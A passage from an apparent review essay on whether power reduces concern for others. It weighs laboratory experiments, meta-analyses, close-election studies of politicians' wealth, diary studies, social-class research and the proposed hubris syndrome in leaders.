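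Two papers from 2025 report that power makes people more helpful. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) focuses on help that doesn't raise the helper's status, so a wish to be admired can't explain it. The result is surprising because Blader and Chen linked fair treatment to status rather than power. But people may help others without treating them fairly, as when a manager gives generously to a colleague in trouble but refuses to explain a decision to the people it affects.

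Cai and Yang (2025), in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality*, propose that powerful people help because they feel grateful. In a survey of 193 people, those with a greater sense of power felt more gratitude and were more willing to help, whether or not they could expect anything in return. In an experiment with 199 people, having power led to more gratitude than lacking it, and gratitude in turn led to more reciprocal helping.

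As in other such comparisons, the difference in gratitude may come from powerlessness. Reciprocal help is also the kind a secure ruler has least reason to give, because the ruler needs nothing from anyone. The survey did link feeling powerful to giving help that brings no return, but people who feel powerful may also be happier or richer, and so find it easier to help.

These papers make it hard to argue that power generally makes people selfish, but they don't show that it generally makes people kind either. A few studies with opposite results are a poor basis for estimating the average effect, which meta-analysts have estimated by pooling many more studies.

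### How close the experiments come to unchecked rule

The experiments may disagree partly because they differ in what they give participants and in what participants can do with it.

| Design | What participants receive | Whom they can hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled power (the dice experiment; Imada and colleagues) | A memory, and perhaps a feeling | Usually nobody | The feeling may be weak or absent |
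| Assigned role (Kipnis; the prime ministers and civil servants) | A title and some instructions | Imaginary workers, or nobody | People may act as they think a boss should |
| Role with real money (Bendahan and colleagues) | Control over other people's pay | Real but anonymous followers | More power also means a bigger temptation |

The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues come closest to unchecked rule. The leaders decided alone, their followers could not resist or complain, and no one could hold them to account. They also knew what other people thought was right and could ignore it without penalty.

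Even so, a leader in the second study could take at most $1.20 from any one follower in a round. It is unclear whether larger stakes would make people more or less selfish, because some who would take $1.20 from a stranger would never ruin one, while others who resist $3 would take a fortune. The leaders also couldn't imprison anyone, and they never had to see a follower they had made worse off.

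The experiments also leave out much of what might change a ruler. Leaders and followers were anonymous and did not communicate, for example, so no one could flatter the leaders in the way Tobore describes. The leaders also held power only briefly. In the second Swiss study, they were students who made fifteen decisions and collected an average of about $59. Some studies have run longer. In one field experiment, described on an LSE blog, researchers followed 108 managers and leaders over ten workdays. But they tried to change how powerful the managers felt, not how much authority they had, and ten days is still very short compared with the three years Lind had spent in charge.

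## What meta-analyses find

Meta-analyses suggest that power makes people bolder, but its average effect on helping is close to zero. Meta-analysts try to include every study that fits a stated rule, because a few selected experiments could make power look harmful, harmless or even good for people.

To pool studies, analysts convert each result to the same unit, such as d, and weight it by its precision, usually one divided by the squared standard error. In the invented example of people naming emotions, the first study had 50 people in each group and a d of 0.5, and the replication had 500 in each group and a d of 0.1. The replication gets about ten times the weight, so the pooled d is 0.14. This assumes both studies measured the same true effect. If the effect differs between studies, as it may when one team uses word puzzles and another uses money, analysts use a random-effects model,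 which spreads the weight more evenly and would give a pooled d of about 0.25 here.

Researchers often leave studies that found nothing unpublished, so the average of the published ones is too high. Pooling more published studies makes that average more precise but doesn't correct it. Analysts look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect size along the bottom and its precision up the side. Large studies should cluster near the true value at the top, with small ones scattered evenly on both sides below. If the small studies that found nothing are missing, one lower corner is empty, although that can also happen because small studies used stronger methods. Another check uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, and a p-curve shows how the p-values of the significant results are distributed. If there is no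 effect, as many of these should fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies had an 80% chance of detecting it, about three quarters should fall below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05.

Meta-analyses can overestimate an effect when some experiments go unpublished. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on what it calls a corruptive effect of power, measured by how many important pieces of private information people shared. The effect shrank from r = 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third. If the researchers had published only the first, a meta-analyst would have recorded 0.24 instead of an average of about 0.15.

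### Rewards, moods and boldness

The largest synthesis is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), by Tyler Sabey and three colleagues. It tests that theory by pooling 1,712 effects from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants. It covers four approach outcomes, such as attention to rewards and unrestrained behavior, and four matching inhibition outcomes, such as attention to threats and holding back.

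Sabey and colleagues conclude that the theory is well supported, and that power is more strongly related to approach outcomes than to inhibition outcomes. They also found that power influences behavior indirectly, mostly through people's feelings rather than their attention or thinking. This partly answers Magee and Smith's complaint that the theory's middle step lacked direct evidence. But a good mood may also make people feel powerful, and pooled correlations don't reliably show which came first.

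*Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an article on the work from the W. P. Carey School of Business, adds that feeling powerful pushes people towards action more strongly than feeling powerless pushes them towards caution. That does not follow from the difference between approach and inhibition outcomes. Powerful people might pay more attention to rewards than powerless people only because powerlessness makes rewards seem out of reach. Testing this would require neutral control groups, which most of these experiments lack.

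Neither empathy nor moral behavior is one of the eight outcomes, though moral behavior seems to be covered as one kind of bold or restrained behavior. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business article, powerful people were more likely to help others and to speak up, but the research also linked power to aggression and sexual harassment. A theory can correctly predict all of these without showing whether power makes people worse.

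### Accuracy in reading others

In 2015, Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu pooled studies of how social position relates to accuracy in judging other people. They included social class and dominant personality as well as power, and their results differ by type of position and type of test.

People whom researchers put in a higher position remembered other people's words better. Overbeck and Park tested this kind of accuracy with their professors, and it is closer to memory than to empathy. In live conversations, people in a higher position were worse at judging what their partners' signals meant, but Hall and her co-authors doubt this result because of problems with the methods. For instance, ambiguous signals from the partners had produced such a result in Hall's own role-play.

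A dominant personality made no overall difference to how well people read others on standard tests, but this average combined two opposite results. People who were dominant in an empathic, responsible way read others better, while those who were dominant in an egoistic, aggressive way read them worse. These are differences between kinds of people, so they may reflect who seeks power rather than the effects of having it.

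Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese (2020) similarly conclude that powerful people are neither more nor less accurate about others, and that accuracy depends on whether they see their power as a responsibility or an opportunity. They also conclude that powerful people stereotype others more, see them as less human and judge them more negatively. These conclusions are compatible, because a powerful person could recognize that an applicant is desperate and still think of him as a nuisance.

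Other summaries are more negative. Tobore states without qualification that power decreases empathic concern and makes people worse at reading expressions and tones of voice. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, which compares the effects of power with differences between men and women, describes people with low power as more cooperative, more inclined to take others' perspectives and more motivated to apologize.

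The results of a meta-analysis depend heavily on which studies it includes and how much weight each one gets. Many Labs 3, which found almost no effect on perspective-taking, had nearly twelve times as many participants as all five of the 2006 studies combined, so it would dominate any average weighted by sample size.

### Harmful acts and helpful ones

Two Chinese teams have pooled studies of behavior with a more obvious moral side. Wei and Jiao combined 261 effects from 154 papers in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (2025). They sorted the behaviors into four groups. The two most relevant here cover harmful ways of pursuing a goal (such as dishonesty, aggression, corruption and abusive leadership) and acts of helping, donating, trust and self-sacrifice.

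Power correlated with harmful behavior at 0.19 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.25) after correction for imprecise measurement and at 0.11 before correction, or roughly d = 0.4 and 0.2. Its correlation with helping was −0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to just above zero. So power seems more clearly related to doing harm than to withholding help.

The estimate for harm has weaknesses. The harmful group also includes competition and excessive corporate takeovers, which may be unwise or unpleasant but are not clearly immoral. Many of the studies are surveys, in which the kind of people who gain power could explain the link. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2024), a preprint, reports checks for missing studies that included funnel plots and a calculation of how many null results would cancel each finding. For harmful behavior, it would take 6,971. That number offers limited reassurance, because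 it assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero, and because far fewer of them could still shrink the effect a good deal.

Wei and Jiao also compared people's actual position with how powerful they felt. Position had a correlation of only 0.09 with approach behavior, both good and bad, compared with 0.23 for felt power. Perhaps many people in high positions do not feel powerful, since position and felt power had a correlation of only 0.42. But people who describe themselves as influential on a questionnaire may also describe themselves as bold, which would inflate the correlation between felt power and approach behavior.

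Position was even related to slightly more inhibited behavior (0.09), a broad category in which Wei and Jiao include both helping and keeping silent. They suggest that some people in high positions don't realize they have power, and so behave like people without it. Tost would probably attribute the result to the duties that come with real positions. Only five samples contributed to this result, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

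Feeling powerful was also more strongly related to approach behavior in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. On the index the researchers used to measure this acceptance, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and their estimate implies a correlation about 0.16 higher in China. They argue that bosses have more freedom where few people question them. This fits the prediction of Keltner and his co-authors that accountability restrains the powerful, but China and the United States differ in many other ways. With a newer version of the index, the interval for the effect barely excludes zero.

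The second meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), covered only temporary feelings of power produced in experiments. It pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. Its three-level model accounts for the fact that effects from the same paper are not independent.

The overall effect of power was not significant. The average was about −0.08 in Hedges' g (d with a small correction for small samples), both for behavior that researchers observed and for behavior that participants reported, with intervals from about −0.3 to 0.15. These results are compatible with no effect or a small effect in either direction.

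The effect of power on helping did not clearly depend on how experimenters created the power. The average effect was −0.10 in experiments that gave people a role or actual control, and −0.03 in those that used methods such as the recall task. This does not support Tost's idea that real power makes people feel responsible. In one of Tost and Johnson's experiments, actual control increased prosocial behavior (g = 0.40) while recalled power hardly did (0.06), but the pooled studies do not show that pattern.

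About a third of the effects came from unpublished work, which is a better safeguard against publication bias than a funnel plot. Published studies showed slightly more helping by powerful people than unpublished ones did (−0.03 compared with −0.16), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If journals preferred evidence that power corrupts, the published studies should have shown less helping.

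### How opposite effects cancel

These results seem to conflict, but acting on impulse can make people more selfish or more helpful. If power reduces inhibition, it could lead people to act on selfish impulses. It could also make someone quicker to help a stranger who collapses in a crowded station, when they would otherwise hesitate because nobody else is moving.

Suppose researchers choose half of 200 people at random and give them power over others. They then give all 200 people $10 each and let them pass some of it to a stranger. In each group, half are inclined to be generous and half to keep the money, but the people without power all cautiously give $5, whatever their inclination.

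| | Without power | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift from people inclined to give | $5 | $8 |
| Average gift from people inclined to keep | $5 | $2 |
| Average gift from everyone | $5 | $5 |
| Average time to decide | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

A meta-analysis of many studies like this would strongly support the approach theory, since powerful people decide three times as fast. The average effect on giving would be zero, even though power changed how much each kind of person gave by $3, because the changes went in opposite directions. DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern for moral identity.

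The spread of the gifts would reveal the difference. If gifts vary with a standard deviation of $2 within each kind of person, the overall standard deviation is $2 among people without power and about $3.60 among people with it. Researchers could check for this in data from existing experiments, without knowing which participants were generous beforehand. If powerful people's gifts varied no more than powerless people's, amplification would be much less plausible.

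Sabey favours amplification. He told the W. P. Carey School of Business that "power is like caffeine" because it strengthens what would normally be there, and he advises choosing decent people for powerful posts or training people before they take them. But a finding that powerful people both help more and harass more on average does not establish amplification, because power might make everyone more active, so that the same manager becomes both more helpful and more aggressive. Testing amplification requires studies that measure people's dispositions first. *Out of Control!?* (2015), by Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues, summarizes one such line of work, in which people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when they focused on themselves as individuals than when they focused on their relations with others.

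Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation between power and harmful behavior lies between −0.17 and 0.51 in 80% of studies, and the true correlation between power and helping lies between −0.37 and 0.23. If these correlations follow a bell curve, power goes with less harm in about a quarter of settings and with more helping in nearly four in ten. Some of this variation must come from different measures and methods, but it seems too large for one average to describe what power does.

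How to classify helping is also a problem, because helping can't test the theory if both more and less of it count as support. Wei and Jiao count helping as inhibited behavior, so less of it supports the theory. The W. P. Carey School of Business article presents more helping as an example of the boldness that power brings.

### Helping when other people can see

Zhu and colleagues tested ten possible reasons why the results on helping vary, including age, sex and culture. Only two made a clear difference: whether other people could see the behavior, and whether the appeal for help stressed a benefit to the helper or to others.

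| Condition | Number of effects | Average g, powerful compared with powerless | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others could see the behavior | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |
| Appeal to the helper's own benefit | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| Appeal to the benefit of others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |
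| Appeal not specified | 89 | −0.13 | −0.32 to 0.06 |

Yao Qi and colleagues ran an experiment on donations with 35 people in each group. Those who felt powerful gave more than those who felt powerless when the donation was public and the appeal stressed the donor's own benefit (g = 0.50), but less when the donation was private (g = −0.52). The average across the two conditions would be almost zero.

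The two explanations are hard to separate because half of the ten visible effects also involved an appeal to self-interest. People may have given more because others were watching, because they expected to benefit, or because they expected to benefit from being watched.

The large figure for visible helping is also less secure than its interval suggests. All ten effects come from East Asian or other Eastern samples, and four of them appear to be two experiments that Zhu and colleagues entered twice, once from a dissertation and once from a published article. The group sizes and proportions of women are identical in each pair. Those four include the three largest effects. The unweighted average of the other six is still about 0.6, so the direction of the effect doesn't change, but they come from only two papers.

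The list of individual studies also includes about twenty effects whose intervals are on the opposite side of zero. One experiment has an effect of −0.88 and an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. The researchers may simply have reversed the signs of these effects and forgotten to reverse the intervals, but any mistake about which results to reverse would change the averages.

Visibility may also explain part of the weak negative correlation Wei and Jiao found between power and helping. They counted conspicuous helping, which people do partly to be seen, separately from ordinary helping, so their helping category leaves out some of the help that powerful people seem most willing to give.

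If the pattern is real, it fits the earlier finding by Imada and colleagues that people who felt more powerful cared about their reputation nearly as much as anyone else. It also fits the behavior of the Swiss leaders who took their followers' money, since they chose anonymously. Powerful people may be more generous when they benefit from it.

Most people in power benefit from a good reputation because others can act on a bad one. Lind's staff can complain to the mayor, who can replace her. A ruler whom nobody can hold to account does not need anyone's support, so if public generosity is mainly a way to keep a position, the ruler no longer has a reason for it. Such a ruler might then behave in public much as powerful people do when nobody is watching.

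The ruler might still want admiration for its own sake, and so could continue building hospitals and granting pardons indefinitely. But a ruler with total control also decides what the public sees, and could hide the prisons. The estimate for unseen behavior would therefore still be the better guide to how prisoners are treated, although its interval includes zero and it compares powerful people with powerless ones, who may be unusually helpful. Researchers could separate the desire for admiration from the fear of consequences by giving powerful people an audience that cannot reward or punish them.

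## Managers, politicians and the wealthy

Most people in the experiments held power for less than an hour, and many only recalled a time when they had it. Managers, politicians and rich people keep their advantages for years and can do serious harm with them. But countries don't choose their ministers at random, so if ministers are less considerate than people in other jobs, they may have been that way before they entered politics.

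The table ranks four ways of studying such people by how well they separate selection from change through power, starting with the best.

| Design | Comparison | Main remaining problem | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close elections | Narrow winners with narrow losers | Office brings offers and contacts as well as power | Mostly wealth |
| Before and after | People who gain a post with similar people who do not | Those who rise may already have been changing | Income |
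| Diaries | The same person at different moments | A good mood may make people feel powerful | Feelings, thoughts and relationships |
| Social class | Richer people with poorer people | The rich may always have been different, and wealth is not power over others | Lying, giving and moral judgement |

Unfortunately, the studies that deal best with selection mostly measured money, while those that measured how people treat others deal with it worst.

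### Elections decided by a few votes

Suppose two candidates for a state assembly get 20,010 and 19,990 votes. If eleven of the winner's voters had switched, the loser would have won. Either candidate might be greedier, but over several hundred such races, greedy people should be about as common among the narrow losers as among the narrow winners. If the winners later differ from the losers, holding office is probably the cause.

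To estimate the effect of winning office, researchers plot an outcome such as later wealth against each candidate's margin of victory or defeat. They fit one line to the losers and another to the winners, then measure the gap between the lines where the margin is zero. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Candidates in India's state elections must publicly declare their assets. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these declarations to compare winners with runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and the difference remained when they looked only at close elections. Over a five-year term, that would make a winner roughly 15% to 30% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount. The gains were larger in more corrupt states and for politicians who became ministers.

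Ministers may be abler or greedier than ordinary members, so that last comparison could reflect who becomes a minister rather than the effect of being one. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers compared ministers with former ministers who had been re-elected but whose party had lost control of the government. The current ministers' assets still grew over 6% a year faster.

The earlier version also reported that winners who had not recently held office gained nothing compared with the runners-up, and may even have lost a little, while incumbents who won again gained more than 12% a year. This difference could arise because holding office gradually weakens people's scruples. It could also arise because experienced members have better contacts and more influence to sell, which is closer to the researchers' own explanation, or because scrupulous newcomers leave politics sooner.

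These figures may be too low, because a politician who takes bribes can put the money in a relative's name. They also cover only people who stood for election twice, since nobody else had to file a second declaration.

*MPs for Sale?* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2009) compared the wealth at death of British members of parliament who first entered the House of Commons between 1950 and 1970 with that of candidates who never got in. One analysis compared narrow winners with narrow losers, and another matched winners with losers of similar age, schooling and occupation. Serving in parliament almost doubled the wealth of Conservative members but had no discernible effect on that of Labour members.

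Conservative MPs gained largely through outside jobs, which were legal. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. Nigel Lawson, one of the best-known cases, resigned as Chancellor of the Exchequer in October 1989. Four months later, while still an MP, he joined the board of Barclays Bank for £100,000 a year, about four times his parliamentary pay.

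Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that Labour members gained nothing because the trade unions that funded their party had enough control to stop them from selling their services to anyone else. If so, the difference between the parties had more to do with what members were able to do than with how office changed their characters. Office may have made Labour members greedier too, but they had fewer ways to act on it.

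Both studies give good evidence that office makes some politicians richer. Neither measured empathy, and wealth is a poor indicator of it, because a minister can grow rich and still care about the people in his district, or lose all interest in them without taking any money.

Researchers can also use close elections to study behavior directly. In Zambia, politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election played games that measured reciprocity, or how readily they returned favors. Holding office made them more likely to do so. This is evidence that office changes people, but it is hard to say whether the change is for the better, because a politician who returns favors is more useful both to loyal constituents and to anyone who offers a bribe.

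### Before and after a promotion

Few managers are chosen in close elections, so researchers can rarely compare narrow winners with narrow losers. They can instead follow people from before a promotion until some years after it, and compare them with similar people who were not promoted.

Suppose the city had tested all its building inspectors every year for concern about others, on a seven-point scale. Marta Lind, the invented inspector who became head of the department, scored 6.0 before her promotion and 5.2 three years later. Over the same three years, the average score of the colleagues the city passed over fell from 5.5 to 5.3. Lind's score fell by 0.8 and theirs by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the promotion is a fall of 0.6. Researchers would need to repeat this calculation across many promotions to trust the result.

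Lind started out 0.5 points above her colleagues, but this difference doesn't affect the result because the researchers compare only changes in scores. Selection for a fixed trait therefore can't produce the result. But the city may have promoted Lind because she was already becoming harder. To check this, researchers need several years of scores from before the promotion.

Comparing Lind with colleagues who were passed over can also mislead. If they became bitter, their concern for others might fall as much as hers, and the study would wrongly suggest that her promotion had no effect.

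Berg (2020), in *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, applied this kind of comparison to candidates for the Swedish parliament. Winning a seat could make them better off, mostly because members' official pay is relatively high. Drawing a salary is not misconduct, so this is even weaker evidence about character than the Indian and British results.

The same method would be much more informative if researchers used it to track new managers' personality, trust in others and generosity. They should not rely only on what the managers say about themselves, since someone who has stopped noticing other people may sincerely report that nothing has changed. Subordinates would notice a change sooner, but they would need anonymity to report it.

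### The same person at different hours

Diary studies deal with selection by comparing the same people at different times. Pamela Smith, who proposed the social distance theory with Magee, took this approach with Wilhelm Hofmann in *Power in everyday life* (2016). They repeatedly asked people during their daily lives what position they were in and how powerful they felt. The participants were 210 American adults, according to Medical Xpress' *How individuals experience the psychological effects of power and powerlessness* (2016).

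Almost half of the participants reported being in a high-power position at some point, though moments of powerlessness were more common. How powerful people felt usually matched their position, but they sometimes felt powerful even while someone else had power over them.

People's sense of power depended more on the situation than on who they were. On the same day, a city official might feel powerful when she refuses a permit, powerless when the mayor's office phones, and even more powerless when her teenage son ignores her. Nearly 58% of the variation in felt power was within the same person over time, and the rest was between people. The true within-person share is probably somewhat lower, because careless answers also make a person's ratings vary.

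Treating managers as powerful and everyone else as powerless is a problem in research, because a middle manager may spend more of the day taking orders than giving them.

In their diary study, Smith and Hofmann found stronger effects of low power than of high power. Schaerer and colleagues had warned that powerlessness may have caused the effects attributed to power in many experiments without a control group, and the diaries suggest that the same may be true outside the laboratory. Responsibility was also prominent in the diaries, which supports the argument that it matters whether powerful people feel a duty to others.

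Comparing people with themselves does not show whether feeling powerful or being friendly came first. Someone who has slept well may feel cheerful, powerful and friendly all at once. Diaries also cannot detect slow changes. If ten years in charge had made Lind colder at every hour of the day, comparing her mornings with her afternoons would miss it.

Tyler Sabey, who later led the large meta-analysis of approach and inhibition, studied how much people's sense of power varies during a working day. A manager might rate her power at 5 out of 5 while leading her team, 1 while her own boss is training her, and 3 in an office-wide meeting. Her average would be 3, the same as that of someone whose rating stays at 3 all day.

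Sabey, Rodell and Matta (2020), in *To and Fro*, predicted that such swings would make people consider others' perspectives more and contribute more to their teams, but also leave them frustrated and exhausted. Data from 845 matched responses by 103 employee-coworker pairs largely supported these predictions.

If shifting between feeling powerful and feeling powerless makes people better at taking others' perspectives, a manager who regularly has to take orders gets some practice in seeing things as a subordinate does, while someone who is always in charge gets none. But these shifts were not randomly assigned, so something else could explain the link. For example, a day with many meetings gives people more chances to feel both powerful and powerless, and also more colleagues whose views they have to consider.

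### Why rich people are a poor test

People often have wealth without power over others, or power over others without wealth. A retired dentist with three million dollars may have nobody who depends on her, while a badly paid clerk in a benefits office decides whether forty families can pay their rent. Money reliably gives people personal power, such as the ability to ignore a rude boss or move away from a difficult neighbour, but it gives them social power only over people who need the money.

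Studies of rich people are therefore better for testing theories that attribute the effects of power to independence, such as Fiske's, than for learning how controlling others changes someone. Psychologists who study class reason in much the same way. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* explains their view that poorer people pay more attention to those around them and become more willing to help because they lack economic independence and have to rely on others.

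The best-known evidence comes from Paul Piff and four colleagues, including Keltner, who published seven studies in 2012. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* summarizes the findings. People of higher social class were more likely to break the law while driving, take valued goods, lie in a negotiation and cheat to improve their chances of winning. In the last study, the researchers prompted some people to think about the benefits of greed. Among them, richer and poorer people were about equally inclined to behave unethically, which suggests that attitudes to greed mattered more than money.

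At least one of these findings has since failed to replicate. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) repeated 22 studies of class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half of the effects replicated. The original negotiation study, which had 108 participants, found that people of higher class lied more. In the replication, they were no more likely to lie in Switzerland and less likely to lie in the other three countries, though the correlations were tiny in the United States and France (−0.03) and larger in India (−0.12).

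The negotiation was hypothetical, and people may not admit that they would lie in a real one. Batruch and colleagues did not repeat the studies of drivers or of cheating. Still, the negotiation result reversed in three large samples, so it is not good evidence that the rich are dishonest.

People of higher class scored higher on narcissism and entitlement in the United States, France and India, but not in Switzerland. Yet when Batruch and colleagues pooled the four samples, people of higher class reported slightly more compassion on eight of nine measures of class. One of the nine was the sense of power, and most of the conclusions stayed the same whichever measure they used. So people may well feel more important without caring less about others, although the compassion results rely on what people said about themselves.

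### Sacrificing one person for several

Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) reported that people of higher class were more willing to harm one person to benefit several, a choice closer to those rulers face. Batruch and colleagues found the same in the United States and India, the only two countries where they could test it. But when they pooled the samples and measured class by income or education, people with more income or education were less willing to sacrifice someone.

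In a second study, with 91 people, Côté and his co-authors tested whether a lack of empathy could explain the difference. Each participant made a decision about four other people, who had five experimental dollars each. Every dollar was a ticket in a raffle for $50. The participant could take up to five dollars from one person, and the other three would each get two dollars for every dollar taken. Taking all five would leave one person with nothing and the others with 15 each, raising the group's total from 20 to 45. The participant gained nothing either way.

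Participants with higher incomes took more from the losing member. The difference shrank or disappeared when participants first had to imagine how that person felt and write at least three sentences about it. Côté and his co-authors concluded that richer people may sacrifice others more readily because they empathize with them less.

Babcock, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement*, repeated this study twice, with 226 and then 295 people, nearly six times the original sample in total. The first replication found no such effect, but the second found a pattern like the original. After combining all three studies, they concluded that the true effect could be as large as Côté and his co-authors had reported or close to zero.

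Even if the effect is real, taking the money isn't clearly wrong. Leaving all four people with five dollars spares one of them a loss of five dollars but forgoes 30 dollars for the other three. It would be more worrying if richer people took the money without thinking about the person who loses it, but then asking them to write three sentences about that person would be an easy remedy.

### Are richer people less generous?

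Researchers disagreed for years about whether richer people are less generous. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* recounts that richer people gave less to strangers in American experiments, while European researchers often found the opposite. In one of the European studies, doctors gave more than nurses and nursing students did. This comparison is unusually relevant because doctors have authority over others in the hospital as well as higher pay, but it cannot show whether working in medicine made them more generous or they were already generous when they chose it.

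*Social class and prosociality* (2025), the largest synthesis, supports the European findings. Junhui Wu and seven colleagues pooled 1,106 effects from 471 studies in 60 societies, with about 2.3 million participants. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 (95% interval 0.055 to 0.075). The result was almost the same whether researchers used objective measures, such as income, or asked people how they saw their own rank.

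With a correlation of 0.065, class would explain only about 0.4% of the variation in helping, so you could hardly predict how helpful someone is from how rich they are.

| Kind of prosocial behavior | Correlation with higher class |
|---|---|
| Giving up time, money or other resources | 0.079 |
| Only intending to help | 0.039 |
| In public | 0.065 |
| In private | 0.016 |

The difference between public and private helping resembles what Zhu and colleagues found for feelings of power, though it is much smaller. Richer people may help partly to be admired. Batruch and colleagues tested this with an experiment in four countries, where people could donate raffle tickets publicly or privately. They found no clear sign in any country that the setting affected richer and poorer people differently.

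*Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that many of the 471 studies were correlational and that most took place in rich Western countries. The results therefore can't show that money makes people kinder. But they count against the simple idea that independence from others makes people stop helping, because a strong effect of this kind should make the rich help noticeably less.

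But helping is also a smaller sacrifice for wealthier people. A poor family that gives away $50 might have to go without several dinners, while a rich family would hardly notice the difference. If both cared equally about a neighbour in trouble, we would expect the rich family to give more. Wu and colleagues explain their result by the higher relative cost of helping for poorer people. Wealthier people could therefore help slightly more often even if they cared slightly less, and researchers would have to compare gifts that involve the same sacrifice to find out whether they do care less.

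### Power with somebody watching

Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, describe how most laboratory studies of power differ from life in organizations. Participants usually deal with each other only once, whereas coworkers may deal with each other for years. Participants' decisions often affect nobody, and they rarely have to answer for them. They may even feel powerless from the start, because the experimenter tells them what to do and pays them.

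Managers and politicians make decisions that matter and keep dealing with the same people afterwards, but they nearly always have to answer to someone. A manager who humiliates an employee still needs that employee's work, and the employee may complain or leave. So if researchers found that managers were as considerate as anyone else, it could be because power does not reduce concern for others, or because managers who stop caring still have good reasons to behave well.

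Studies of politicians are somewhat informative because politicians face different checks on their power. Indian politicians gained more wealth in corrupt states, and British members of Parliament gained wealth only in the party without strong union control. Bastos (2025), in *The Private Gains from Political Office*, found a similar pattern among Brazilian mayors by comparing narrow winners with runners-up. The average mayor gained only modestly, but in municipalities with weak institutions, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than that of the runners-up.

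In all three countries, politicians profited most where others could do least to stop them. These findings suggest that accountability prevents a good deal of self-serving behavior, and that studies of ordinary managers and politicians probably understate what people would do without it. They do not show that unchecked power changes anyone, because a mayor in a well-run town may want bribes just as much as one in a badly run town but be afraid to take them or never be offered any.

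Researchers could learn more by following officials who move from a badly run place to a well-run one and checking whether they still neglect people when they can do so without risk to themselves.

The experiment in which Swiss students divided money removed nearly all accountability, but only for fifteen decisions. The field studies cover people who held real authority for years, all of whom faced some check on their power. Even a minister in one of India's most corrupt states has to win the next election, and opponents can read the same asset declarations that the researchers used.

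## Rulers with few constraints

Absolute rulers come closest to holding unchecked power, and some have held it for thirty years or more. Many seem to get worse the longer they rule, but other things that happen to them in that time could be the reason.

A general who seizes a country at 45 and still rules it at 75 might jail a few dozen opponents a year at first and thousands a year by the end. Power may have hardened him, but a man who seizes a country by force was probably fairly hard already. Other changes could also help explain the rise in arrests. He has survived two attempted coups, which would make almost anyone more suspicious. He is thirty years older and perhaps ill, and his security chief tells him that the prisoners are foreign agents. His feelings are also hard to judge because most of what historians know about them comes from a courtier who owed him everything and an exile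 who wanted him dead, both of whom had reasons to distort their accounts.

Long-serving rulers are also an unrepresentative sample, because it excludes those who lost power earlier. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2022), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, argue from African and Latin American cases that conflict between governments and dissidents affects how long leaders stay in power. If repression helps rulers stay in power, those who have ruled longest will be more repressive on average, even if no ruler becomes more repressive over time.

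Nearly all autocrats have had reason to fear a coup or a revolt, so their record is not direct evidence of whether a secure ruler would behave better.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist who was British foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks that high office can give people a personality disorder. In 2009 Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson reviewed a hundred years of US presidents and British prime ministers and proposed 14 criteria for what they call hubris syndrome. Nine of these overlap with the criteria for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder, according to Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*. The other five are meant to be unique to the syndrome:

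- identifying with the country so closely that the leader sees its interests and their own as the same
- using the royal "we" or speaking of oneself in the third person
- an unshakable belief that some higher court, such as history, will vindicate them
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- being so sure of the moral rightness of a plan that its cost and practicality stop mattering

To qualify, a leader must show at least three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of these five. The symptoms must also appear after the leader gains power, so the claim is that holding power changes the leader.

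Owen and Davidson concluded that five of the leaders they considered, about one in seven, had the syndrome: President George W. Bush and prime ministers David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. They thought others had some hubristic traits without the full syndrome. According to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, Owen also tried to exclude people whose behavior might have another medical cause, such as depression or alcoholism. Theodore Roosevelt, for example, showed some hubristic traits, but Owen thought he also had bipolar disorder.

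For the study, both authors relied on biographies and other accounts instead of examining these leaders. The writers of those accounts generally knew how events had turned out. If the occupation of Iraq had gone well, biographers might have described Bush and Blair's confidence as resolve. Owen was also not a neutral judge, since he had led a rival party against Thatcher in the 1987 election.

Selten wants psychiatrists to take the syndrome seriously but acknowledges problems with the diagnosis. Leaders who have the syndrome are very unlikely to agree to an examination, so nobody can check in the usual way whether several experts would reach the same diagnosis. It is also hard to distinguish from narcissistic personality disorder, which starts by early adulthood. Selten knows of no study that has systematically followed the syndrome's course.

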